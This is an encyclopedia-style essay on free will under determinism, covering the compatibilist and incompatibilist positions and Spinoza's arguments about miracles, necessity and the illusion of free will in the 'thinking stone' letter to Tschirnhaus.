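# Free will under deterministic laws: Spinoza's argument and the compatibilist and incompatibilist responses

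## What determinism says and what it seems to threaten

Free will is the control people ordinarily think they have over their own actions. A person weighs what to do, picks one course when others seem open, and can deserve praise or blame for the choice. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens at other times. The philosophical problem of free will is largely whether people can have free will if determinism is true.

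Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677), a Dutch philosopher, held that everything in nature, including human choices, follows from earlier causes according to nature's laws. He concluded that free will is an illusion, although he thought people could achieve another kind of freedom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza*, he was one of the first modern philosophers to both defend determinism and deny free will. Some who reject his conclusion think free will is compatible with determinism, while others deny determinism.

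### Determinism

The thesis has a short formal statement. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment in the remote past; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* suggests 100 million years ago, long before there were any people. Let L be a statement of all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth at all, for instance that a certain woman walked her dog this morning. Determinism is the thesis that, for every such P,

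□((P₀ ∧ L) → P)

or in words: necessarily, if P₀ and L are both true, then P is true. The box means "necessarily", and it covers the whole conditional. It does not attach to P alone. For all the formula implies, the woman might have stayed at home if the remote past or the laws had been different. The formula excludes only the combination of that past, those laws and no walk. Someone who adds that the past and the laws could not have been different either is a necessitarian, and some commentators think Spinoza was one.

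Determinism concerns the state of the whole world because distant things can later affect what happens here. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Mary, who notices a bright blue star one night and stays outside a little longer to enjoy it. A month earlier, the light from that star, Sirius, had not yet reached the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would have omitted something that affected what Mary did. To fix her behaviour a month ahead, the description must cover everything within a light-month of her, and to fix the entire future it must cover all of space.

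Hoefer also explains why the definition mentions states of the world and not ordinary causes. Suppose Ted sees that the football is on, feels thirsty and goes to the fridge for a beer. These events seem more like his reasons for going than a threat to his freedom, and they don't guarantee that he goes, since the phone might ring or he might change his mind. It is much more alarming if the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that Ted goes to the fridge.

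In most physical theories that could be deterministic, the present state and the laws fix the past as well as the future. Writers on free will tend to ignore this, because the past seems settled and beyond anyone's control in a way that the present does not. Hoefer and a few others have used this symmetry to argue that determinism leaves room for free agency.

People often confuse determinism with fatalism, the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. If a man is fated to drown on Friday, he will drown whether he goes sailing or stays in bed. Determinism doesn't imply this. Earlier events may settle what people choose, but people still choose, and their choices have effects. If the man drowns because he decided to go sailing, then without that decision, other things being equal, he would have lived. The eighteenth-century philosopher Baron d'Holbach compared a human being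 to a swimmer carried along by the current whether he consents or not. Kadri Vihvelin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), reports wide agreement on both sides of the debate that this way of thinking is a mistake.

Determinism is also different from predictability, although the most famous picture of determinism combines them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could calculate the whole future from that knowledge. A deterministic world need not contain anyone able to do this. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, Newton's laws fix a ball's path exactly. Yet two shots at almost the same angle will be far apart after several bounces off the obstacle, so a tiny error in measuring the first angle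 soon ruins the forecast. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. Physicists can predict very accurately how long half of a lump of radium will take to decay, and they could still do so if nothing determined when a particular atom decays.

Determinism also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, though older writers almost always treated the two as the same. A cause can make its effect more probable without guaranteeing it. If some causes work like that, the past might allow more than one future even if every event has a cause.

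### Alternatives and sources

One thing people want from free will is alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action open to them when they choose. The incompatibilist Peter van Inwagen describes a man who must either resign his chairmanship or lie to the members, and who could do either. If determinism is true and the man lies, the state of the world before his birth, together with the laws of nature, already entailed that he would. Vihvelin compares such a life to travel along a road that never forks. Other roads lead elsewhere, but none of them is a continuation of the road the traveller is on.

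This is suggestive but not yet an argument. The fact that the man will lie does not imply that he is unable to resign, and to think it does is to repeat the fatalist's mistake. An incompatibilist needs a further premise, usually that no one is able to act in a way that would require a different past or different laws, and the formal argument for incompatibilism depends on it.

People also want sourcehood, which means that the action originates in the agent in whatever way responsibility requires. Making choices that have effects isn't enough, since a dog does that, in a way, and nobody thinks a dog deserves blame as an adult does. Some philosophers have concluded that the explanation of an action must end with the agent if the agent is to be responsible for it. Roderick Chisholm wrote in 1964 that each of us, in acting, is "a prime mover unmoved". Determinism rules this out, because the chairman's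 lie came from his ambition, his ambition came perhaps from his upbringing, and so on back to a time before he existed. A compatibilist can answer that Chisholm asked for too much, and that an action is a person's own if it comes from his or her beliefs, values and deliberation in the right way, whatever produced them.

Philosophers disagree about whether these are two demands or one. Martin Luther, when his accusers told him to renounce his criticism of the Church, allegedly replied that he could do no other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the case to show that an action can be free, and fully the agent's own, without any alternative. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects this reading, arguing that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List is a compatibilist who thinks that free will requires alternatives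 and that a determined agent can have them. He agrees with the libertarians about the requirement, though not about determinism.

### The positions

Two questions separate the main views: could there be free will in a deterministic world, and do people in fact have it?

Compatibilists hold that free will is compatible with determinism. They usually also believe that people have free will, but they don't have to believe this or that determinism is true. Incompatibilists hold that free will and determinism can't both exist, and they disagree about whether people have free will. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political doctrine) hold that people do, and infer that determinism is false. Hard determinists hold that determinism is true, or near enough, and infer that nobody has free will. Spinoza's denial of free will puts him close to the hard determinists, but the label doesn't fit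 him well because he also wrote at length about how to become free.

Free will sceptics answer no to the second question regardless of whether determinism is true. They think people lack the free will needed to deserve blame or praise, and that chance in the laws of nature would not supply it. Some, such as Galen Strawson, think this kind of free will is impossible for any creature like us. Vihvelin calls this position impossibilism and distinguishes it from incompatibilism. If free will is impossible, then trivially no deterministic world contains it, so without this distinction Strawson would count as an incompatibilist even though he thinks determinism is irrelevant.

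Many recent authors use "compatibilism" for the claim that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, which is not obviously the same as the claim that it is compatible with free will. John Martin Fischer, for example, thinks determinism would take away free will but leave people with the weaker control that responsibility needs.

Compatibilists and incompatibilists may mean different things when they say what an agent is able to do. An Estonian who could learn Finnish quickly may truthfully say that she can speak it, but also truthfully say that she can't if someone needs an interpreter tonight. Perhaps compatibilists who say that a determined agent can do otherwise consider only facts about the agent and the immediate surroundings, while incompatibilists include the whole past and all the laws. Van Inwagen rejects this explanation. He says both sides mean by "able" what ordinary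 speakers mean when they are deciding what to do, so one side is wrong.

In the 2020 survey results on PhilPapers' *Free will* page, 59.16% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83% towards libertarianism and 11.21% towards "no free will". The last group includes both hard determinists and sceptics who think determinism is irrelevant to whether we have free will. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the percentages may not match the profession as a whole. Opinion seems fairly stable. Among departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, support for compatibilism rose from 59.08% to 62.81%, while support for libertarianism fell from 13.75% to 12.81% and for "no free will" from 12.24% to 10.03%.

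### Whether the world is deterministic

Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Even Newton's mechanics, the theory that inspired Laplace, may not be deterministic. In 2003 the philosopher of physics John Norton described a frictionless dome of a particular shape with a ball at rest on top. Newton's laws permit the ball to stay there for ever, but they also seem to permit it to start sliding at any moment, in any direction, with nothing to set it off. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.

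Whether quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, is deterministic depends on how one interprets the theory. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic. It describes how a system's wavefunction, the mathematical object that represents the system's state, changes over time. Chance enters, if at all, when a measurement gives one definite result. According to collapse theories, which are indeterministic, the wavefunction then jumps to a single outcome, and the theory gives only the probability of each outcome.

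Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, proposed in 1957, removes the jump. Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and the Schrödinger equation always holds. David Bohm's 1952 theory restores determinism differently. It gives every particle a definite position at all times and adds a second equation to guide its motion, so the probabilities reflect ignorance of exactly where the particles started. On a suitable assumption about those starting positions, the theory makes the same predictions as the standard one, so the usual kinds of experiment cannot distinguish between them. Bohm's theory does not yet cover everything in modern particle physics.

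Physicists disagree widely about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers. The Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach and traditionally a collapse view, had the most support, at 36%. Another 17% preferred interpretations on which the theory describes only what observers know, while 15% chose many-worlds, 7% Bohm's theory, and 4% theories in which collapse happens spontaneously. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, so a vote for Copenhagen is weak evidence that a physicist believes in fundamental chance.

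Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about what would follow if determinism were true, and we can work that out without knowing whether determinism is true.

A discovery that determinism is false might also change very little. Hoefer imagines a world that runs on deterministic laws except that, once every thousand years in a region a thousand light years in radius, a particle appears from nowhere. Determinism is false in that world, but anyone who worried about it would still have the same worry. The actual world may be a little like this. The effects of quantum chance might cancel out well below the scale of a human body, leaving everything people do as fixed as under strict determinism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this possibility "near determinism".

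If chance affects human decisions, the future is open in the way libertarians require. They must still explain why a person would have more control over a choice that could have gone either way, given everything about that person up to that moment, than over a determined one.

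## The sun halted at Gibeon: Spinoza's argument that nature cannot break its laws

In the biblical book of Joshua, five kings attack the city of Gibeon, and the Israelite commander Joshua marches to defend it. During the battle he calls on the sun to stand still, and it stops for about a day while his army wins. Spinoza discusses the story twice in his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), a book about how to interpret the Bible and why states should let people philosophise freely. He was willing to believe that the day had been unusually long, but he denied that anything, including a human choice, had ever happened contrary to the laws of nature or outside them.

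In chapter 2 Spinoza argues that the meaning of the passage is plain. Joshua, and perhaps the author too, believed that the sun goes round the earth and that it stopped that day. Some later readers knew that the earth moves and tried to find that in the text. Spinoza thought this ridiculous, since nobody has to believe that Joshua, a soldier, was also a learned astronomer. Joshua saw the light last longer than usual and didn't know why. The story mentions a hailstorm, so Spinoza suggests that ice in the air may have bent the sunlight more than usual, or that there may have been some other cause, which he doesn't look into.

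Spinoza's suggestion about ice is weak physics. Refraction normally delays sunset by a few minutes, and a hailstorm is very unlikely to extend that to a day. But Spinoza was much surer that there was a natural cause than that he had found it, and he gives his reasons in chapter 6, *Of Miracles*.

### The argument against miracles

Spinoza complains that most people imagine God and nature as two separate powers. They think God does nothing while nature runs its usual course, and that natural causes stop working when God acts. He responds with an argument about what God is, which goes roughly as follows.

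1. God necessarily understands each thing as it is.
2. God's will and God's understanding are the same. So God also necessarily wills each thing as it is.
3. Nothing is necessarily true except by God's decree. The universal laws of nature are therefore God's decrees, and they follow from the necessity and perfection of God's nature.
4. An event contrary to those laws would be contrary to God's decree, understanding and nature.
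5. So anyone who says that God acts against the laws of nature must also say that God acts against God's own nature, which is absurd.
6. Therefore nothing happens in nature contrary to its universal laws.

Someone could accept all six steps and still believe in miracles. A 1689 English translation, transcribed in *Spinoza on Miracles*, distinguishes things done "contrary to Nature" from things done "above Nature". Perhaps no law forbids a dead man from coming back to life, but nature lacks the power to revive him, and God supplies it.

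Spinoza answers that nature has no such limits. Its power is God's infinite power, and its laws extend to everything that the divine intellect conceives. If nature were limited, God would have made it so weak that he had to keep coming back to help it. Besides, a miracle happens in nature, wherever its cause may be. If it doesn't follow from nature's laws, it interrupts the order that God established through them, just as an event that broke those laws would. Spinoza therefore sees no difference between an event against nature and an event above it.

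This second argument adds the claim that every event follows from the laws of nature. If Spinoza had shown only that no event conflicts with the laws, they might still leave events open, just as the rules of chess, even when nobody breaks them, don't settle which legal moves the players will make. He will need the stronger claim when he turns to people.

Spinoza defines a miracle as an event whose natural cause people, or at least the person narrating it, cannot explain by comparing it with something familiar. He says most people think they understand a thing once they have stopped wondering at it. The ancients called an event a miracle when they could remember nothing similar that they took for granted. Whether Joshua's long day was a miracle therefore depends on what the people describing it knew. They also had a motive for saying that their god had stopped the sun, because some of their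 neighbours worshipped it.

Spinoza finds support in the Bible's details. The sea opens for the Israelites after a strong east wind has blown all night, and the locusts reach Egypt on one wind and leave on another. When the sea returns and drowns the Egyptians, the narrative mentions no wind, but the song of Moses in the next chapter does. These details give him only weak support, since a God who works miracles might use the wind. He also allows no passage to count against him, concluding that irreligious people must have inserted anything in the Bible that provably contradicts the order of nature, so his case has to depend on the philosophical argument.

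Spinoza also tries to show that broken laws would not support belief in God. God's existence is not self-evident, he says, so people must infer it from ideas so certain that no power could overturn them. Anything contrary to nature would also be contrary to those ideas. If an event could really violate nature's laws, the ideas would be open to doubt, and so would God's existence. Belief in such an event, he concludes, leads to atheism. Few believers who rely on miracles would accept that their faith rests on ideas of this kind.

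### God, or Nature

The God of this argument differs from the God most of Spinoza's readers worshipped. Spinoza explains his conception in the *Ethics*, published in 1677, shortly after his death. A substance, in his vocabulary, exists in itself and can be conceived without conceiving anything else. A mode exists in something else and must be conceived through it, as the round shape of a coin is a mode of the coin. The coin itself isn't a substance by Spinoza's standard, though most people would call it one, because it depends on metal, a mint and much else. He argues that there is exactly one substance, which he calls "God, or Nature", and that coins, trees and people are modes of it.

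Commentators disagree about how literally to take Spinoza's claim that everything is a state of God. On the usual reading, a person is a state of God in roughly the way roundness is a state of a coin. Edwin Curley, whose 1969 book on Spinoza's metaphysics started much of the recent debate, thinks Spinoza meant only that everything depends causally on God. On either reading, God doesn't deliberate or choose between plans, and there is no one outside nature to suspend its laws.

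Spinoza sets out his determinism in part 1 of the *Ethics*. Axiom 3 is that a determinate cause necessarily produces its effect, and that without such a cause there can be no effect. According to proposition 16, infinitely many things follow from the necessity of the divine nature, including everything an infinite intellect can conceive. According to proposition 28, each finite thing exists and acts only because another finite thing determines it to, and that thing needs another, and so on without beginning. Spinoza concludes in proposition 29 that "in nature there is nothing contingent", and in proposition 33 that God could not have produced things in any other way or order.

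Every finite event therefore depends on both earlier events and the laws of nature. If ice did prolong the light at Gibeon, the explanation includes the storm, whatever caused the storm, and so on back without end. It also includes the laws by which ice bends light, which hold always and everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the earlier events as an infinite chain of finite causes, and the laws as a finite chain of infinite causes that runs from God through the most general features of nature.

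In chapter 4 of the *Treatise*, Spinoza defines a law as that according to which things of a kind act in "one and the same fixed and determinate way". One of his examples, from physics, is that a body that strikes a smaller one loses as much motion as it passes on. Another, from psychology, is that someone who remembers one thing at once remembers another like it, or something perceived along with it. Rdzak (2021), in *It Is of the Nature of Reason to Regard Things as Necessary*, interprets such laws as descriptions of what follows from the natures of things. On this reading, bodies collide as they do because of what bodies are, just as the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles because of what a triangle is.

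### Human choices as natural events

In the preface to part 3 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza criticises writers who treat a human being as a "dominion within a dominion", supposing that people disturb the order of nature and have complete power over their own actions. He replies that nature's laws are the same always and everywhere, and that people should understand human emotions through those laws, as they should everything else.

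He had already treated human decisions this way in *Of Miracles*. In the first book of Samuel, God promises to send Saul to the prophet Samuel, but Saul arrives not knowing that anyone has sent him. He had been looking for some lost asses and was thinking of giving up when his servant suggested asking the prophet where they were. Spinoza says that God's "sending" was nothing more than these events. Similarly, he takes the Bible's statement that God hardened Pharaoh's heart to mean only that Pharaoh was obstinate. Spinoza lists these cases alongside rainbows and melting snow, as though decisions needed no special treatment.

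Suppose instead that nothing determined Saul's decision. He could have gone home even if everything up to that moment, including his worries, his character and his servant's words, had been exactly the same. His visit to Samuel would be an event in nature that did not follow from nature's laws. By the standard of chapter 6, it would break those laws as much as the halting of the sun would, though nobody watching would have noticed anything odd. This is one of Spinoza's grounds for denying free will, and he also explains why people believe in it.

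Spinoza holds that thought has laws just as bodies do, so the mind is no exception to the laws of nature. In his view, bodies cause changes in bodies and ideas cause other ideas, but neither acts on the other. A person's mind and body are the same thing, conceived in two ways. The physical sequence is complete without a free decision, and the decision itself belongs to an equally determined sequence of ideas.

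A libertarian who follows Chisholm will object that Saul's choice does have a cause, namely Saul. Proposition 28 is meant to rule this out, because Saul is a finite thing and so can produce an effect only if something else determines him to. But Chisholm held that an agent needs no such determination, and a libertarian has no reason to grant the proposition without an argument. An undetermined choice also breaks no law if the laws leave the choice open, as the rules of chess leave open what a player will do. The comparison with miracles therefore works only if, as Spinoza says, every event follows from nature's laws in one fixed way.

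### From unbroken laws to determinism

If a law of nature is defined as a regularity without exceptions, then nothing can break one, because any exception shows that the supposed law wasn't a law. If the sun really did halt at Gibeon, astronomers had the wrong laws. This proof is valid, but it gives no reason to doubt that the sun halted. It also doesn't show that the world is orderly, since an event that fell under no law at all would not break any law.

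Yu (2024), in *Spinoza on miracles and natural laws*, thinks Spinoza distinguished between the natural law that follows from God and the physical laws that people invent. An event may well conflict with an invented law, and people who don't know its true cause will then call it a miracle. This explains why Spinoza could remain calm about reports of strange events, and it means that no such report could refute him.

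Still, one can deny Spinoza's claim that laws follow from the natures of things and ultimately from God's nature, so his conclusion isn't true merely by definition. Some later philosophers hold instead that laws just summarize whatever happens. Timothy McGrew, whom Rdzak quotes, dismisses the argument against miracles as "simply an elaborate exercise in begging the question". Rdzak replies that it draws on Spinoza's whole account of natures. On that account, a miracle would require things to act against their natures and, since everything follows from God, would require God to act against his own nature.

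That reply shows that the argument fits well with the rest of Spinoza's philosophy, but it won't persuade a traditional theist, who can reject step 2. Perhaps God understands many possible histories and wills only one. God might then have decreed from eternity that the earth turns steadily except on one day at Gibeon, and the exception would fulfil the decree instead of violating it. Spinoza thinks this pictures God as a king with favourites. He may be right, but he needs his own account of God to rule out such a God.

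Laws without exceptions could still be probabilistic. Suppose it is a law that a radium-226 atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. One atom decays this afternoon and an identical one lasts 10,000 years. Both outcomes are consistent with the law, and nothing fixed in advance when either atom would decay. In a world with laws like this, there are no miracles, but determinism is false.

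Spinoza excludes such laws by requiring things to act in a "fixed and determinate way", and by taking it as an axiom that a determinate cause necessarily produces its effect. These are assumptions about what laws and causes are, and the impossibility of breaking a law doesn't support them. He doesn't argue for the axiom either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds its motivation in his wider commitments that everything has an explanation, which philosophers call the principle of sufficient reason, and that no explanation lies outside nature.

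Together these come close to implying determinism, and they don't require Spinoza's God. If two atoms and their surroundings are exactly alike, a probabilistic theory can explain why each atom had the chance of decaying that it had, but not why one decays today and the other doesn't. Anyone who insists that there must be a reason for the difference, and that it must lie in the earlier state of the world and its laws, has to conclude that the theory is incomplete. A person satisfied with an explanation of the chances can instead keep a weaker version of the principle and give up determinism.

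So a reader who rejects Spinoza's theology can still recover a large part of his argument. But the principle of sufficient reason is hard to stop once it has got this far. Rdzak reports that Peter van Inwagen and Jonathan Bennett, writing in the 1980s, both argued that it leads to necessitarianism. Take all the contingent truths, those that could have been false, and join them into one enormous truth, C. By the principle, some truth E must explain C. If E is contingent, it is already part of C, and so has to help explain itself. If E is necessary, and a sufficient explanation guarantees what it explains, then C is necessary as well:

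(□E ∧ □(E → C)) → □C

But C was supposed to be contingent. The way out is to say that there are no contingent truths.

Many philosophers treat this as a refutation of the principle, because they find necessitarianism unbelievable. Others weaken the principle, for instance by denying that an explanation has to guarantee what it explains, the same step that allowed for chance in the case of the atoms. Rdzak defends the conclusion. A reader could also apply the principle only to particular events and not to nature as a whole. That would preserve determinism, but it would mean admitting that there may be no reason why the world has the history it has.

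### Whether anything could have been different

Determinism by itself leaves open whether the past could have been different. Melamed (2023) argues in *Spinoza and Crescas on Modality* that determinism and necessitarianism are independent of each other. There might be many possible worlds, each of them deterministic, or only one possible world, which contained an event without a cause.

Melamed's second case depends on defining determinism in terms of causes. If determinism instead means that the remote past (P₀) and the laws (L) entail every event, then necessitarianism implies determinism, but only trivially. If a woman necessarily walks her dog, then P₀ and L entail that she does, whether or not they have anything to do with it. Spinoza held both that events are necessary and that their causes make them so, and the second claim mattered just as much to him.

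Until about fifty years ago, nearly all readers took Spinoza for a necessitarian. Curley disagreed, and the dispute is over whether finite things inherit God's necessity. Anything that necessarily follows from something necessary is itself necessary. In Spinoza's view, God exists necessarily, and so do the permanent, universal features of nature that follow from God, which he calls infinite modes. But in proposition 28 he traces each finite thing to earlier finite things, with no first one. Curley proposed that finite things follow partly from these earlier things and partly from the infinite modes, which he identifies with what the laws of nature describe. On this reading, the laws are necessary, but a different series of finite things could have obeyed them.

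An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject illustrates what is at stake with a closet that has to be as full of shirts as possible, as Spinoza thinks nature is. The closet might still have held an entirely different set of shirts, or an orange plaid shirt in it might have been blue, or had one pocket instead of two. A strict necessitarian denies that any of these alternatives was possible.

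Curley's best evidence is the first axiom of part 2 of the *Ethics*. Spinoza writes there that "it can happen equally", as far as the order of nature goes, that a particular person exists or doesn't. The difficulty with Curley's view is explaining why this whole series of finite things exists and not another. An earlier finite thing can't explain it, since every finite thing belongs to the series. If God's nature fully explained it, the series would be necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Modal Metaphysics* (2007), Curley has conceded that on his reading the series has no explanation.

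Don Garrett's answer, first published in 1991, is that the infinite series of finite things, taken as a whole, follows from God's nature. No single member follows from it when considered apart from the others, and Garrett thinks this is all Spinoza means when he denies that finite things follow from God's "absolute nature". On this reading, everything in the series is necessary because the whole series is. Critics doubt that a series can follow from God in a way that its members don't. They argue that one can't cover everything on a desk with coffee without covering each thing on it. Garrett's defenders can reply that Spinoza's order of nature is more than a collection of separate objects, and that the members may depend on the whole.

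Melamed sides with Garrett and offers a new reading of the axiom. Taken at face value, it conflicts with determinism as well as necessitarianism, because Spinoza normally uses "the order of nature" for the whole system of causes, including finite things. Curley and his co-author Gregory Walski suggest that here he means only the laws, but Melamed finds little evidence for this. He looks instead at how Spinoza uses the axiom a few pages later, to show that a human being is not the kind of thing that exists at all times. So "it can happen" probably means that it sometimes happens and sometimes doesn't. People are born and die, but each birth and death may still be necessary.

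Melamed also points out that Spinoza uses "contingent" in two senses. In the first, a thing is contingent if its own essence doesn't determine whether it exists, and every person is contingent in this sense. In the second, a thing is contingent only if nothing at all determines whether it exists, and no thing is contingent in that sense.

The texts support Garrett's reading. Spinoza demanded a reason for the non-existence of even a single triangle, so it is hard to believe he thought the whole history of the world could lack one. Curley and Walski rely partly on charity, arguing that necessitarianism is too implausible to attribute to a great philosopher without strong evidence. But its implausibility is a better reason to reject necessitarianism than to think that Spinoza rejected it.

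The dispute bears on whether Saul, who was searching for lost asses, could have gone home instead of visiting the prophet. On both readings, the past and the laws left him only one course. Many compatibilists say that a determined agent could still have done otherwise, and that if he had, either the past or the laws would have been different. David Lewis called the small difference in the laws a "miracle", in a technical sense. On Curley's reading, the laws could not have differed, but Saul might have gone home if the past had been different at every earlier moment, since the same laws would have led from any shared moment to the same decision. On Garrett's reading, no other past was possible. Saul's going home was then as impossible as a square circle, although the impossibility came from its causes and not from a contradiction in the idea of his going home.

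## The thinking stone: Spinoza on the illusion of free will and the freedom that remains

In October 1674 Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a young German nobleman and mathematician, wrote to Spinoza in defence of free will. Following René Descartes, he thought people could tell from their own experience that they were free. A mutual friend, Georg Hermann Schuller, passed the letter on. In his answer, now numbered Letter 58, Spinoza asks his reader to imagine a moving stone that becomes conscious and believes it is moving because it wants to.

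### Tschirnhaus's letter and the stone

Tschirnhaus suggested that Descartes and Spinoza might both be right, since they used the word "free" differently. According to *Tschirnhaus crítico de Spinoza* (Olesti, 2021), Tschirnhaus took Descartes to call a thing free if no cause compels it, and Spinoza to call it free only if no cause determines it to anything. He conceded that definite causes always determine what people do, so nobody is free in Spinoza's sense. But he thought that these causes often don't compel people, who are then free in Descartes's sense.

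He used his own letter as an example. He said he had no absolute power over external things, since he would have written sooner if his travels hadn't prevented it. But as long as he was healthy, he could move his hand to write or not, and nobody could deny, without contradicting their own consciousness, that he could think he wanted to write or think he didn't. Someone had asked him to reply at the first opportunity, which gave him a cause to write, but he was sure he could have refrained. He added that if external causes forced people to act, nobody could acquire the habit of virtue and all wickedness would be excusable.

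Spinoza replies that he doesn't know where Tschirnhaus found this definition. Spinoza himself calls a thing free if it exists and acts solely from the necessity of its own nature, and compelled if something else determines it to exist and act in a fixed way. Freedom therefore depends on where the necessity comes from. God, for example, understands himself necessarily but also freely, because the necessity comes from his own nature.

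Suppose someone throws a stone, and it keeps moving after it leaves the hand. In *Carta LVIII*, a 2013 Portuguese translation of the letter, Spinoza says this motion is compelled because it has to be defined by the push of an external cause, not because it is necessary. He says the same holds for any individual thing, however complex. Now suppose the stone can think and knows that it is striving as hard as it can to keep moving, but knows nothing of what produced this effort. It will believe that it is completely free and that it keeps moving only because it wants to.

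Spinoza thinks people who boast of free will are like the stone. An infant believes that it freely wants milk, an angry child that he freely wants revenge, and a timid child that he freely wants to run away. A drunkard thinks he freely decides to say things he will wish he had kept to himself once he is sober. An onlooker can see roughly what is moving each of them, but they don't see it themselves.

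The drunkard is the most useful of these examples, because the stone's thoughts are imaginary and nobody knows what an infant believes. He is doing what he wants, nobody is forcing him, and it probably seems to him that he could stop talking. The next morning he blames the wine. Spinoza thinks sober people differ from him mainly in that the causes of their desires are harder to see. A defender of free will can answer that a sober person, unlike the drunkard, can usually consider what will happen if he speaks and stay quiet for that reason, and that perhaps free will is this ability.

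Spinoza argues that people control themselves in these cases because the desire is weak and the memory of something else easily overrides it. They conclude that they can control all their desires, but when a desire is strong, they often see the better course and follow the worse.

Spinoza then answers Tschirnhaus's claim that causes led him to write without compelling him. If "compelled" means acting against one's will, Spinoza grants that people are sometimes not compelled, and even that they have free will in this respect. But if it means acting necessarily, he denies that anyone is ever free. The request for a reply made Tschirnhaus want to write because he was in a state of mind in which such a request could move him. He might have ignored it if he had been in the grip of a violent emotion.

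Tschirnhaus appeals to consciousness as evidence of freedom, and Spinoza asks what consciousness he means, beyond the kind that the stone has. A man who dreams that he wants to write has no power not to dream it. Yet people make decisions in dreams and believe they make them freely. Olesti concludes that the experience of freedom is indistinguishable from the experience of an illusion of freedom. Tschirnhaus needed to be able to tell them apart, since he was using the experience as evidence.

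Spinoza answers the worry about virtue by asking who told Tschirnhaus that a firm and constant character can come only from a free decision. Olesti points out that if reading the *Ethics* makes someone wiser, the reading is one of the causes of that wisdom, so determinism doesn't make it useless. Spinoza also denies that necessity makes wicked people any less dangerous.

The stone example by itself proves nothing about human beings, because Spinoza stipulates that something pushed the stone and that it doesn't know this. Tschirnhaus could agree that such a stone would be mistaken but deny that he resembled it. To show that he resembled it, Spinoza needs the proofs in the *Ethics*.

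### The will and its causes

Proposition 32 of part 1 denies that any will, finite or infinite, is a free cause. Willing is a way of thinking, so each act of will is a finite mode, and by proposition 28 some other finite thing must determine it. An infinite will would still be a mode, and God's nature as a thinking thing would have to produce it. In both cases something other than the will determines it, so it can't be a free cause by Spinoza's definition. He infers that God doesn't act from free will.

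Proposition 48 of part 2 applies this to people by denying that the mind has an "absolute, or free, will." *The Causes of Our Belief in Free Will* (Melamed, 2017) reconstructs the proof as follows.

1. The human mind is a finite mode of thought.
2. Only God is a free cause, because only God exists and acts from the necessity of his own nature.
3. God is not identical with any mode. (Spinoza leaves this unstated.)
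4. Therefore the human mind is not a free cause.

This argument is valid, but it shows only that the mind isn't free in Spinoza's own sense. A libertarian can accept that nobody's choices follow from their nature alone and still hold that free will is the power to make a choice that earlier causes leave open. Spinoza excludes that power by citing proposition 28 again, so his case against an undetermined will is exactly as strong as his case for determinism.

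Spinoza has a separate argument against Descartes that doesn't depend on determinism in the same way. Descartes thought judgment involved two faculties, the intellect and the will. The intellect presents an idea, such as that the tower in the distance is round, and the will accepts it, rejects it or waits. In his view, the intellect is limited but the will can extend to anything, so people fall into error when they assent to things they don't clearly understand. They are free to avoid error by suspending judgment.

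In the *Ethics*, Spinoza denies that there is a faculty of will. He says there are only particular acts of will, and "the will" is a general term for what they have in common, as "stone-ness" is for stones. In proposition 49 he adds that an act of will, in the sense of affirming or denying something, is nothing apart from the idea it concerns. His example is the judgment that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One can't make this judgment without the idea of a triangle, and he says the idea can't exist without the judgment. So the affirmation belongs to the idea, and no further act of assent is needed.

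The second half of this is doubtful, because a child may know what a triangle is before learning anything about the sum of its angles. Spinoza says he picked the example at random, but geometry suits his argument unusually well, since the angle sum does follow from what a triangle is. He needs the same result for ordinary beliefs, and he has a better example for those.

Descartes would say that a child who thinks of a winged horse, and perceives nothing else, can picture the horse without granting that it exists. Spinoza replies that to perceive a winged horse is to affirm wings of a horse. Nothing else in the child's mind excludes the horse's existence, so he will take it to be there. An adult doubts it because he has other ideas, such as ideas about what horses are like. For Spinoza, people who say they are suspending judgment have only noticed that their idea is inadequate. This can happen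 even in a dream, when someone dreams that he is dreaming, and nobody supposes that dreamers can freely suspend judgment about what they see.

Opponents also asked what would happen to a man placed exactly between food and drink, equally hungry and thirsty, like the donkey known as Buridan's ass. If he has no free will to break the tie, he will presumably starve. Spinoza accepts this, and says he doesn't know whether to consider such a man an ass, just as he doesn't know what to think of someone who hangs himself, or of children, fools and madmen. Melamed notes that Spinoza himself, in his earliest works, had used some of the arguments for free will that he rejects in this passage.

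Spinoza's account of belief is attractive even to someone who doubts his determinism. People can't usually decide to believe that it is raining. If assent were a free act separate from understanding, it would be hard to explain why they can't. But a libertarian can give up free assent and still hold that people freely choose what to do. Spinoza still needs determinism to answer that claim, and if he establishes it, he must also explain why nearly everyone believes in free will.

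### Why people think they are free

Spinoza first gives this account in the appendix to part 1. People are born ignorant of the causes of things, and they all want what is to their advantage. They think themselves free because they are aware of their desires but never think of the causes that dispose them to have those desires. He returns to the account after proposition 35 of part 2, as an example of his view that error is a lack of knowledge and not a positive thing in the mind.

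Melamed argues that desire, awareness of the desire, and ignorance of its causes are each necessary, and together sufficient, for the belief to arise in this way. A creature that wanted nothing would have no desires to think free. One that had desires but was unaware of them would have no beliefs about them. Someone who saw every cause of her desires would experience them as she experiences rising in a lift, as something she could already fully explain.

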